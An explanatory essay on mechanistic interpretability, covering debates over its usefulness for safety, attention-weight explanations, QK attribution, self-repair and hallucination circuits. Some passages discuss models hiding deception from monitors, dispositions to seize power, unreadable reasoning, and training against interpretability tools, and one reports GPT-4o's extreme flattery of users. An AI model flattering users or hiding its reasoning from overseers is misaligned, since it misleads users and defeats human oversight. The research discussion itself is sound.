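How far researchers are from understanding a large model is therefore mostly an empirical question, and they disagreed about it publicly in October 2026. Nick Cammarata, who had helped pioneer the study of individual neurons at OpenAI and had long been pessimistic, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that researchers had misread the evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. A famous neuron in InceptionV1 responds to both cats and cars, and Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape that both have. Almost no neurons in that network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% of them were after improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data. If he is right, some of the difficulty in interpreting networks that discouraged the field came from a design flaw that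 can be fixed.

Other researchers were less impressed. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Potts called the essay little more than a hunch, and Nanda found it interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's computation. Cammarata agrees that the essay does not offer a full solution and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

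Hilton's percentage can't be a measurement, but there is good reason to think the true figure is low. When researchers replace part of a network with their explanation of it, the result often performs worse than a much smaller network would. A commenter on Segerie's post gave the example of curve detectors, where the explanation recovered about half of the loss. Even small models get the easy half of the performance, so the commenter guessed that the explanation captured well under 10% of the information. The commenter would be more hopeful if explanations of *randomly chosen* parts did reasonably well, even if each one took a lot of work. That would be a fair test of whether the mechanism is out of reach, and passing it wouldn't require explaining the entire model.

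### Fifteen years of results

Hendrycks and Hiscott base much of their case on the field's record, which they describe as high investment with roughly no return. Some of their examples count against mechanistic interpretability more than others.

Hendrycks and Hiscott begin with feature visualisation, which generates images that strongly activate a neuron and which Olah and colleagues used on the curve detectors. They object that typical images are strange and abstract, and that the clear ones tend to be hand-picked. They then turn to saliency maps, some of which barely changed when researchers set layers of a classifier to random values. Those maps can't have been showing what the classifier had learned. This is damning for saliency maps, but Olah proposed circuits as something different from them.

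Their other examples involve language models. Researchers found a convincing pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron in BERT, an early language model. When they used a different collection of sentences, the pattern vanished and the neuron responded most to something else. In 2023 a DeepMind team spent months finding the components that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, used for one task. When the team changed the task's format slightly, those components explained less of the model's performance. DeepMind also tried using sparse autoencoders to detect harmful intent in users' messages, but a simple baseline did better.

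The Chinchilla and autoencoder results are the most serious because they concern methods that researchers had hoped to use on large models. Seven months after the essay appeared, the DeepMind team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gave similar disappointments as reasons for the team's change of direction. However, Potts notes in *Methodological disaster zone* (2026) that a later paper reports sparse autoencoders can beat simple baselines at steering. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's own MLP neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from autoencoders, so the autoencoder may not always be necessary.

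Potts thinks the complaint about returns is unfair and lists improvements that came from studying networks. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a new attribution method to find a record-setting image classifier. The discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, an alternative to the transformer. Studying how transformers represent word order produced better ways of encoding it, which helped make very long inputs possible. Potts uses this last example against the "Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton's claim that simple methods with more computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Scaling the old encoding would not have been enough, and the new ones didn't require anyone to build knowledge of language into the model.

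These benefits are real, although Potts includes some of them by counting informal analysis and trial and error as interpretability. They also make AI more capable, which is different from making it safer. Segerie also cites the architectures inspired by induction heads, but as evidence that interpretability may be harmful. Potts agrees with the critics to a surprising extent about interpretability's safety record.

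Potts gives the example of the extreme flattery that ChatGPT's GPT-4o began to show in April 2025. People noticed it from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. No one has publicly reported finding a circuit responsible for it. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability, draws the opposite lesson in *On Optimism for Interpretability*, pointing out that tests before release missed the problem and that it became apparent only when users complained. This shows a weakness in the tests but gives no evidence that examining the model's internals would have caught the problem.

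Potts, writing in August 2025, had no success story in safety to cite. The steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 come closer, since developers learned something from both that they could not have learned from the models' outputs alone. Neither required a circuit, however, so they support Hendrycks and Hiscott's preference for high-level representations at least as much as they support Potts. In October 2026, Stephen Casper, a policy researcher at Harvard, still considered mechanistic interpretability one of the least effective routes to safety. The interpretability researcher who reported this in *Mech Interp is a La Croix of Actual Safety Research* (2026) was surprised to find the argument convincing. By this account, too many papers find a correlation using the Jacobian lens, or a "cheating direction" in some model, and go no further.

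### What a correct explanation would be good for

If the research succeeded, one could list all of a model's features and look for dangerous ones. Segerie, who calls this plan "enumerative safety" after Nanda, considers it doomed. A feature that responds to guns might belong to a model that helps people shoot someone or to one that recognises weapons in order to refuse. Knowing how dangerous each feature is tells us little about what the features do in combination. The abilities that worry people, such as hacking or awareness of one's own situation, are made of many ordinary parts, such as knowing the date and what the user wants. Removing that knowledge would make the model worse at its job. CeSIA's textbook chapter *Critiques of Interpretability* repeats the objection.

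This objection is decisive against a bare list of features, because the list doesn't show whether the gun feature leads to a refusal or to instructions. A circuit would show this. Segerie replies that checking every circuit is the same plan as checking every feature, only with larger units, and that a system can deceive people through its interactions with the world even if no part of it is deceptive.

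Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher whom Segerie quotes, argued that a model might be disposed to seize power if it ever had the chance, yet have no plan to do so, just as a factory cleaning robot has no plan for what to do in a jungle. This is a serious problem for tools that read a model's current activations, because there would be no plan there to find. A full account of the model's algorithm would also describe what it does in situations it hasn't met, but critics think such an account is unattainable.

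Segerie argues that, as a general rule, whatever someone wants to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it. Segerie wrote that if DeepMind discovered deception in a model, it would most likely do so through ordinary prompting. Segerie also expected the first human-level systems to write out much of their reasoning in English, which would be far easier to monitor than activations, and gave a probability of about 60% to a set of hypotheses along these lines. Hubinger replied in the comments that a model need not write down its deception in a readable form, and that the alternatives to interpretability are even harder. Monitoring written reasoning, Segerie's preferred alternative, looks weaker now that later models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 can do more without writing out their reasoning.

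Potts would also rely on behavioural tests for now. If Potts's livelihood depended on judging a model's risk correctly, Potts would pay large teams of people and AIs to attack the model, and would invest in interpretability for when such tests start to fail. This answers Segerie only if interpretability is ready by then.

The post's broadest argument is that even complete success at interpretability would not make AI safe. We fully understand how atomic bombs work, and they are still dangerous. Reading the mind of Voldemort, the villain of *Harry Potter*, would not make it safe to share a room with him. People could misuse a model they understood perfectly, and competitive pressure could lead companies to build one they knew was dangerous. Yudkowsky adds that the consequences of an AI's actions depend on a world we don't fully know, so we can't determine whether the results will be good by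 inspecting its outputs. Training a model against what an interpretability tool detects also rewards the model for becoming harder to read.

No result in interpretability could refute the point about bombs, which applies equally to behavioural tests and representation engineering. Segerie accepts that a version of it applies to alignment research in general. It is an argument about priorities, which Segerie uses to recommend more work on governance and coordination. In June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects at ARENA, a training programme for AI safety, were about interpretability.

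Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, agreed in the comments that junior researchers probably concentrate too much on interpretability. But he strongly disagreed with judging new science by whether anyone can already describe its uses, since nobody could have listed the applications of electricity before knowing what it was. Segerie answered that this argument would justify any research, and that people still need to compare specific plans and their difficulties. Ngo's argument is a reason to fund some interpretability research, but it can't be used to decide how much.

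In a later review of the post, Segerie stood by its view of priorities but said some of its claims were now incorrect. Segerie had become more optimistic about interpretability, mainly because of sparse autoencoders and representation engineering. Hendrycks and Hiscott count sparse autoencoders among the failures of mechanistic interpretability and recommend replacing it with representation engineering.

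## How much of an output attention patterns and heads explain

The critics' most damaging examples are explanations that looked convincing until somebody tested them, and attention patterns have a similar history. Researchers read heat maps of attention as explanations for years before anyone traced a circuit in a language model. In 2019, several groups tested whether the highlighted words were the ones that mattered to the output and found that often they weren't. But researchers studying attention heads have more recently found that an explanation that takes attention patterns as given can fail just as badly.

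### A large weight on a short vector

Suppose a head gives 90% of its attention to one token and 10% to another. It multiplies each weight by the vector its OV circuit produces for that token, $x_j W_V W_O$. If this vector has a length of 0.1 for the first token and 5 for the second, the contributions have lengths of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The second token adds more than five times as much to the residual stream as the first, even though the first looks nine times as important on an attention heat map.

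Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured the product of each attention weight and the length of the vector it multiplies in BERT, an early transformer that fills in missing words. Many of BERT's heads put large weights on commas, full stops and the marker that separates two passages, but the vectors for these tokens were so short that they contributed little. For the separator, weight and length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the two largely cancelled out. This supports an earlier guess by Clark and colleagues that a head attends to the separator when it has nothing useful to copy. BERT also gives common and rare words about the same attention, but the vectors for common words are much shorter, a difference the weights don't show.

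For most tokens the correction is smaller than in the example above, since the length typically varied by about 22% around a head's average. But *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) reports more extreme cases in GPT-2, where tokens with little attention weight can have much longer value vectors than the rest.

Even the corrected numbers leave out most of an explanation. A long vector has no direct effect on the logit of "Mary" if it is at right angles to the direction that raises that logit, and two long vectors can cancel each other out. The numbers also don't show why the head attended to one token and not another, and they cover only the head's output, which MLP layers then process. If heads bring "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" to the final position of an addition problem, some later component still has to turn them into "ends in 5", and the attention pattern would look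 the same if that component produced "ends in 4" instead.

### The dispute of 2019

Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of which words matter, and changing the weights should change the prediction. They tested both expectations on film reviews, tweets, news articles and hospital records, and on question-answering and sentence-comparison tasks.

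Most of the experiments used bidirectional LSTMs, an older design than the transformer. An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and updates a running summary. A bidirectional LSTM does this from both ends, so each token gets a vector that depends on the words around it. A single attention layer then averages these vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction such as "positive" or "negative".

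Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each text by attention weight and by how sensitive the prediction was to each word, then measured the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The average for the LSTMs was at most 0.47, and on one news task it was around 0.1. When they replaced the LSTM with a simple encoder that processes each word separately, the averages ranged from 0.48 to 0.84. They suspected that the LSTM's attention weights were misleading because each word's vector already contained information from other words.

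They also kept a trained model fixed and changed its attention weights. In one film review, the model attended mainly to "waste" and gave a very negative score of 0.01. An optimiser found weights that moved the attention to "was" and still gave 0.01. Randomly shuffling the original weights changed the score by a median of only 0.006. Such cases were common, but there were exceptions, such as detecting diabetes in hospital records. There the evidence was often a few telling words, and moving attention away from them changed the prediction a lot.

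Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, reached a milder conclusion from similar experiments with text classifiers. They found that attention weights predicted importance to some extent but were "by no means a fail-safe indicator".

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected to how Jain and Wallace replaced the attention weights. The parts of a model that compute these weights are trained together with the rest of it, but Jain and Wallace had picked new weights separately for each review and hadn't shown that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also thought that attention could provide *an* explanation without being the only one.

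"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed four tests, one of which gave every word equal weight. On the two news tasks, this lowered the LSTM's score by less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model barely needed learned attention weights for those tasks, so they can't settle whether attention explains its output. In another test, the same model was trained eight times from different random starting points to measure how much attention varies between runs. It varied a great deal on the hospital records of patients without diabetes, which makes the alternative weights found for that task less striking.

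The most informative test used a simpler model that processes each word in isolation. On film reviews, this model scored 0.863 with its attention weights fixed to be equal, 0.888 when it learned its own, and 0.905 with the weights fixed to those of the LSTM. The LSTM's weights evidently contained information about which words are useful.

Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained models to imitate the original predictions while attending to different words. This removed their own objection, because a single model now had to produce the unusual weights for every text. They succeeded on all four remaining datasets, although the weights couldn't differ from the originals as much as Jain and Wallace's had. On film reviews, one such model scored 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original. The simpler model scored only 0.700 when it used weights from this kind of model.

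Attention weights can be informative about a task without showing why a model made a particular prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a *plausible* explanation, which makes sense to a person, from a *faithful* one, which reflects how the model reached its prediction. They defend attention as a source of plausible explanations, but accept that their results should worry anyone who wants "one true, faithful interpretation" from it. That concession matters more than the rest of their reply when explaining a hallucination, because a plausible explanation is easy to find and may well be wrong.

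### How far the dispute applies to transformers

A classifier with one attention layer is very different from a transformer with hundreds of heads. In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) point out that attention may matter less in classification than in translation, where making all the weights equal badly damages the model. They also see a problem that gets worse with depth. An attention weight describes one step of the computation, and by that step the vector at a token may already contain information from many other tokens. They recommend saliency methods for finding which input words mattered, since these usually follow the whole path from input to output. They don't think a list of important words can fully explain a deep network either, and they still consider the role of attention worth studying.

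Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, repeated the agreement test on DistilBERT, a small transformer. They combined the attention weights of all its layers into one score per token and compared the resulting ranking with those from five other methods. The correlations were low, between 0.05 and 0.27, but the other methods also agreed little with each other. Two versions of the popular method SHAP correlated at only 0.04 to 0.18. In one sentence almost every method highlighted the word "technically", yet the average correlation was 0.01, because the methods ranked the unimportant words differently.

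Neely and colleagues concluded that researchers should stop judging attention by such correlations. This weakens half of the 2019 case against attention, since a low correlation may only mean that the comparison is bad. It doesn't affect the other half, the experiments with alternative weights, which Neely and colleagues did not repeat. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) surveyed the large literature that followed and found that the research communities involved communicated too little with each other.

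### From attention scores to pairs of features

Researchers who trace circuits have come to treat attention weights as something that needs explaining, whereas everyone in this dispute treated them as a possible explanation. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues wrote that their biggest remaining question about attention was why models attend where they do. They gave the example of a multiple-choice question, where the model has to attend to one of the answers and all the interesting logic is in choosing which one.

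Lindsey and colleagues' feature diagrams, known as attribution graphs, don't show how attention patterns form because they treat the patterns as fixed. This makes the calculation much easier, since a head's output then depends linearly on its input.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing part in July 2025 with a method called QK attribution. It starts by using a sparse autoencoder to write the residual stream at each position as a sum of features:

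$$x_i = \sum_m c_m(i)\, u_m + r_i$$

Here $u_m$ is the direction of feature $m$, $c_m(i)$ is its strength at position $i$, and $r_i$ is everything the features don't capture, together with a constant. An attention score multiplies the streams at two positions. If we substitute the sum for both of them and multiply out, we get

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}} \sum_m \sum_n c_m(i)\, c_n(j)\,\big(u_m W_Q W_K^{\top} u_n^{\top}\big) + \text{terms with } r_i \text{ or } r_j$$

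The score is bilinear, or linear in each position's stream when the other is held fixed, so it splits exactly into one term for each pair of features, one at the position the head attends from and one at the position it attends to. If the first feature has strength 2, the second has strength 3 and the number in brackets is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. If either feature is absent, the term is zero. The researcher then sorts the terms by size and reads off the largest.

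Kamath and colleagues also calculate which heads are responsible for each connection in a graph. For a given head, they multiply the strengths of the two connected features, the attention weight, and a measure of how strongly the head's OV circuit turns one feature's direction into the other's. Their earlier graphs connected features many layers apart, which left too many possible routes through the heads to list, so the new graphs connect only neighbouring layers. But this makes the steps through MLP layers nonlinear, so an explanation may hold only for the prompt it came from.

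### Aunt Sally, World War II and a yellow banana

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The old attribution graph strongly connected "Sally" in the first sentence to the output "Sally". That means the model output "Sally" because it attended to the earlier "Sally", which Kamath and colleagues call "not a useful explanation".

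QK attribution showed that the heads that copied the name "Sally" attended to it because they matched both names in general and the names of aunts and uncles in particular. Kamath and colleagues then suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only where these heads compute their attention scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead. Since they did not change what the heads copy, this is good evidence that these features direct the attention.

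The token "Sally" has this feature because earlier heads attended from "Sally" back to "Aunt". These heads serve as the previous-token heads of an induction circuit, but they don't simply attend to the preceding token. Their scores came mostly from matches between "first name" features at "Sally" and features for a title before a name, such as "Aunt" or "Mr". With "Aunt Mary Sue" in the prompt, the model used two matches in parallel, one for a word that follows "Mary" and one for an aunt's name. Kamath and colleagues did not examine how position affects the choice, which would matter in a text with several aunts.

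The multiple-choice example asks when World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and the model answers "B". Again, the old graph contained only a connection from "B" to "B". With QK attribution, Kamath and colleagues found heads that tend to attend to anything marked with a "correct answer" feature, especially when the prompt calls for a choice between options. To test this, they suppressed the feature on 1945 and added it to one of the wrong years, which changed the model's answer.

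This explains how the model gets from a marked answer to a letter, but not why it marked 1945. The graph suggests that features for the end of the war in the question combine with features for 1945, but the rest is missing because the autoencoder failed to capture parts of the activations. If the model had marked 1865 instead, the same heads would presumably have copied "C", and their attention patterns would have shown the copying working correctly even though the answer was wrong.

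In the banana example, the model is asked to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" It answers "Yes", and if the colour is changed to red, it answers "No". Kamath and colleagues found that both answers drew on roughly the same features at "banana", and that the difference was instead in which heads carried them. They found no clear evidence that the model recalls the colour of bananas and compares it with the colour in the question, as one would expect.

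One set of heads, which the researchers call concordance heads, attended from "yellow" to "banana", while discordance heads attended from "red" to "banana". In the QK circuits, the banana and yellow features together raised the concordance heads' attention scores and lowered those of the discordance heads, and the banana and red features did the opposite. The concordance heads then wrote a feature for a plausible property, and the discordance heads wrote one for a mismatched statement. When the researchers replaced a "yellow" feature with a "red" one, only in the input from which these heads compute their queries, the attention shifted and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Amplifying the output of one of these heads could also reverse the answer.

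The same heads helped the model check "18+5=23". It matched the 5 with a feature at "23" for numbers that are five apart. Again, it didn't seem to work out the sum and compare it with 23.

A graph with fixed attention can't explain the banana answers, because the model makes the comparison through attention. Kamath and colleagues say that for many prompts the choice of head, and its reason for attending where it did, "is the crux of the computation". Graphs with fixed attention were useless for those prompts. One such prompt asks in French for the opposite of "petit" (small). Suppressing "opposite" features in the queries made the model offer synonyms of "petit" instead of "grand".

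These are a handful of short prompts. The method also explains the score of only one position, but the softmax makes the attention to that position depend on the scores of all the others. A head may attend to "Sally" largely because the other positions scored low. Kamath and colleagues can inspect those scores by hand but have no automatic way of finding the important ones.

*Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) presents another recent method, which traces a prediction through both heads and MLP layers. It relies on the fact that both compute weighted sums of vectors, with weights that come from the softmax in a head and are the neurons' activations in an MLP layer. The method starts from the answer's logit and divides the credit for it among the components that contributed to it, then among the components that influenced those, and so on back to the input tokens.

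In GPT-2 small, the token that received the most credit was the right name in 97% of sentences like the one about Mary and John. A method that only detected copying would do equally well, so Chen and colleagues compared the two occurrences of "John". The first kept its credit for promoting "John", while the second, which reveals the repetition, lost it. This didn't happen when the sentence contained three different names. They found the same contrast in Pythia models from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. However, dividing up the credit involves several choices, and Chen and colleagues tried six versions of the method.

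### Does a head have one job?

Kamath and colleagues warn that their labels, such as "concordance head", describe what a head did on one prompt, not everything the head does. To find out what heads do in general, some of the same researchers built HeadVis, a tool that shows a head's attention patterns across a large sample of ordinary text. They used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, *HeadVis*, 2026).

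One early attention head was already known to help work out the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. On ordinary text, it also attended between the pieces of split numbers and long words. The model's tokeniser splits "1776" into "1" and "776", for example, and the head attended from "776" to "1". In "interpretability", it attended from "ability" to "interpret". The head's queries, keys and outputs formed separate clusters for the three behaviours, so the distinction seems to be present in the head's computation, not just in how a person reads the text. Together, the three behaviours covered most of the examples.

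Even when researchers know what a head does, they may not be able to predict its behavior. Judging by the features at work in the year examples, the head seemed likely to treat every year from 1000 to 1999 alike. When Luger and colleagues tested each year in the same sentence, it attended strongly only up to 1986, a cutoff with no sign in the attention patterns or the feature pairs.

The head that picks the letter in multiple-choice questions was activated most strongly by other kinds of text, including dialogues and exercises in labelling sentiment. Its queries and keys formed one continuous cloud without clusters. In every example that Luger and colleagues examined, the head attended to something the model had marked as relevant and copied it. Their best guess is that this is a single job, of which answering multiple-choice questions is one small part, but they aren't sure, and they have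 no description precise enough to test against thousands of examples.

A third head shows why it can be so hard to infer what a head does from its attention on ordinary text. It attended between places and people, but not always between those that belong together. From "Madrid" it attended to Messi and not to Modrić, who had played for Real Madrid. Luger and colleagues suspected that it attends to the odd one out. They wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as being in one country, although one of them wasn't. In 98% of cases, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities.

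The head's query and key matrices produce this behavior. In the residual stream, the vectors for a country and its cities point in slightly similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17 (1 would mean the same direction and −1 the opposite). After the matrices transform them, the average is −0.47, while for a country and foreign cities it is close to zero. A country's own cities therefore get low attention scores, and the head attends most to the foreign city.

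On ordinary text the rule was much less clear. In one passage about a trip to Zambia, the head gave a weight of 0.87 from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to "a", in "we've had a real laugh". The attention pattern alone doesn't show why. The strongest pair of features was "Ivory Coast" at "Ivory" and "Zambia" at "a". An earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity, and had written Zambia features into the residual stream at "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight on "a" fell to 0.08. With the other 51 African countries, the median weight was 0.27.

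Here the head was attending to what the model had stored at "a", and the word itself was irrelevant. This is the mixing of information between positions that Bastings and Filippova warned about, shown in a current kind of model, with the path of the information traced. Even a pattern that looks sensible is therefore limited evidence, because a head can attend to the right sentence of a document and pick up information that may have come from a different sentence.

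Heads may also be the wrong units. Luger and colleagues note that a head, unlike a neuron, can write in many directions, so it can do unrelated jobs and still keep their results separate. Jermyn and colleagues found signs that a single job can also be spread over several heads. They trained sparse features to imitate an attention layer, and needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy when each feature could use only one head. This evidence is indirect, and as of May 2026, Luger and colleagues knew of no confirmed case in a real language model of a behaviour that can be understood only by looking at several heads together.

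### Before or after "and"

Even the best-studied heads had been described misleadingly. The circuit for Mary and John depends on a signal about where the repeated name first occurred, and Wang and colleagues had left open what exactly that signal represents. Researchers later trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of GPT-2 small's attention layers and removed features one at a time. Removing any of three features in one middle layer had the largest effect. Two of them marked a repeated name that had previously come before the word "and", and the third marked one that had come after it, so the signal apparently did not depend on counting positions.

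They checked this without the autoencoders. At the second "John", they replaced the outputs of the two induction-head layers with outputs from very different sentences. These had other names and extra words in several places, but the repeated name was on the same side of "and". The model kept about 93% of its preference for the right name, on a scale where setting those outputs to zero counts as 0%. When they instead changed only "and" to "alongside", it kept about 43%. The preference therefore depends heavily on "and", though evidently not entirely.

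The finding also changes the account of the S-Inhibition Heads, which were thought to turn attention away from the repeated name. They do roughly that when "Mary" comes first, by lowering attention to the name after "and". But if the sentence starts with "When John and Mary", the name after "and" is the right answer, and the same heads raise attention to it.

All three features came mainly from a single induction head. Its attention pattern is typical of an induction head in both kinds of sentence, so a researcher who looked only at the pattern would have had no reason to suspect two different signals. The autoencoders were not good enough to redo the entire circuit, because substituting their reconstructions for the real activations in the first layer and several later ones disturbed the model's performance on the task.

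### When other components compensate

Many of these results depend on interventions, which models partly undo. Wang and colleagues had already found backup heads in GPT-2 small. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model answering factual questions, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on another prompt, then measured how much each later layer contributed to the logit of the original answer.

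In their examples, a later attention layer increased its contribution after the intervention. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the most likely answer, lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, these two changes together made up for about 70% of the loss. Wang and colleagues had wondered whether backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. But this model was trained without dropout, so there must be another cause.

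Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads instead of whole layers, and did so on ordinary training text in models of several families and sizes. They define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct contribution:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit of the right token, and the logit falls by only 0.2 when the head is removed, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers had some self-repair on average. The amount varied greatly between individual tokens, and removing a helpful head occasionally improved the prediction.

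Some self-repair comes from rescaling rather than from backup heads. Before the model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head often shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and the other components' outputs affect the logits slightly more. If the divisor falls by 2%, for instance, a logit of 15 rises by about 0.3. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to this rescaling.

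Kamath and colleagues suspect that heads also compensated for one another in the Aunt Sally experiment. To stop the model from repeating the name, they had to alter the attention of between 3% and 10% of all its heads. When they prevented the remaining heads from changing their attention patterns, altering fewer than half as many was enough.

Measuring a head's direct contribution instead doesn't avoid the problem, because late MLP layers may cancel part of that contribution. McGrath and colleagues ask whether responsibility for an answer lies with the layer that produced it in the undisturbed model or with the layers that would have compensated if that layer had been disabled. It makes sense to explain an answer the model has already given by naming the components that produced it, but anyone who wants to stop the model from giving that answer again also has to deal with the layers that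 would compensate.

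## Why models hallucinate, and what attention contributes

Most of the circuits that researchers have traced in language models produce correct answers. Lindsey and colleagues traced one in Claude 3.5 Haiku that affects whether the model answers a question or declines, and they found a case where it failed and the model gave a false answer. Attention heads carry information through this circuit, but it failed because it treated a familiar name as evidence that the model had the answer.

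### Declining by default

Given only the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without chat formatting, Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Pickleball". It has no information about anyone with that name, but a sentence like this usually ends with the name of a sport, so a random sport is a reasonable prediction. When a user asks the same model, in its role as an assistant, which sport Michael Batkin plays, it responds that it can't find a record of such a person. Fine-tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, has taught it not to guess here. Lindsey and colleagues therefore looked for a circuit that *prevents* hallucination, and then for how that circuit fails.

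The attribution graph for the start of the apology has two competing paths. In one, features related to sport activate features that promote naming a sport. The other runs through a group of "can't answer" features, which are active when the assistant questions a user's premise or says that it lacks information. Features that respond to almost any conversation between a user and the assistant help activate this group, so declining seems to be the model's default. A group of "unknown name" features also promotes declining. These seem to be on by default whenever a name appears, since a generic feature for first names helps activate them.

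When asked about Michael Jordan instead, the model answers "Basketball". Features for Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features. To test this, Lindsey and colleagues activated the known-answer features on the Batkin question, and the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features on the Jordan question, the model sometimes gave one-word replies such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

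Activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan question wasn't enough to make the model decline, although the diagram suggests it should help. The interventions also had to be very strong compared with the features' normal activations to have any interesting effect. A strong enough intervention can change a model's answer in many ways, so these results are weaker evidence about what the features do at their usual strength. Lindsey and colleagues think they have found only part of the mechanism.

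When the researchers asked the model to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors, the model said that it couldn't confidently name one.

On the Batson question, none of the known-answer features were active, and activating them made the model invent a paper. On the Karpathy question, several of them were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. Suppressing them substantially made the "can't answer" features more active, and the model eventually declined to answer. So the model apparently recognised Karpathy's name, which switched off the refusal even though the model lacked the particular fact. Once it was going to answer, a famous paper from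 Karpathy's field was a good guess.

Lindsey and colleagues held attention patterns fixed when they developed this account, four months before QK attribution appeared. If recognising a name also changes where heads attend, their graphs will not show that change.

### Recognising a name changes attention

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found such a change in smaller models. They tested Gemma 2, an open model from Google, on facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They discarded the rest. This sorting is rough, because a model can guess correctly about something it doesn't know.

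They then used sparse autoencoders to split the residual stream at the last token of each name into features. For each feature, they calculated a separation score:

$$s = f_{\text{known}} - f_{\text{unknown}}$$

Each feature's score is $f_{\text{known}} - f_{\text{unknown}}$, where $f_{\text{known}}$ is the fraction of known entities on which the feature is active and $f_{\text{unknown}}$ is the same fraction for unknown entities. A feature that is active on 90% of known names and 10% of unknown ones scores 0.8. To find a feature that works for every kind of entity, the method computes a separate score for players, films, cities and songs, and selects the feature whose lowest score is highest. Reversing the subtraction finds a feature for unknown entities.

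The best features were in the middle layers. The known-entity feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the unknown-entity feature was active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The researchers also tested the features on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. As they had expected, the unknown-entity features were active on these more often, and the known-entity features less often.

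To find out whether the model uses these features, the researchers added the unknown-entity direction to the residual stream at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the user's question. The 2-billion-parameter chat model then declined to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. It also declined to say where LeBron James was born. When the researchers altered the weights so that no component could write in this direction, the model declined much less often. Adding the known-entity direction had a smaller effect on how often the model declined, but in one example it made the model invent a birth date for Wilson Brown, a made-up athlete. The added vectors were large, about twice the usual length of the residual stream vector, and the effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

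The sparse autoencoders were trained on the base model, the version before fine-tuning, yet their features controlled refusals in the chat model. Fine-tuning probably linked refusal to a form of recognition that the base model already had. This agrees well with the circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for familiar names suppress a refusal that fine-tuning introduced.

Ferrando and colleagues also studied the heads that help Gemma recall facts. Early heads gather the parts of a name at its last token. Later heads attend from the final position to that token and retrieve an attribute, such as a film's director. These later heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity direction at a familiar name reduced the heads' attention to it, while adding the known-entity direction increased it. These directions seem to act through the keys, which help determine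 how much attention a token receives.

The experiment shows that recognizing a name as unfamiliar can cause the model to attend to it less. Someone who saw only the attention pattern might instead conclude that the model failed to answer because it didn't attend to the name. Attention is still necessary, since only attention heads can bring the parts of a name together and carry the attribute to the final position. But the recognition happens between these two steps, and the attention pattern doesn't show it. The experiment also leaves open whether the weaker attention contributes to the refusal or merely accompanies it.

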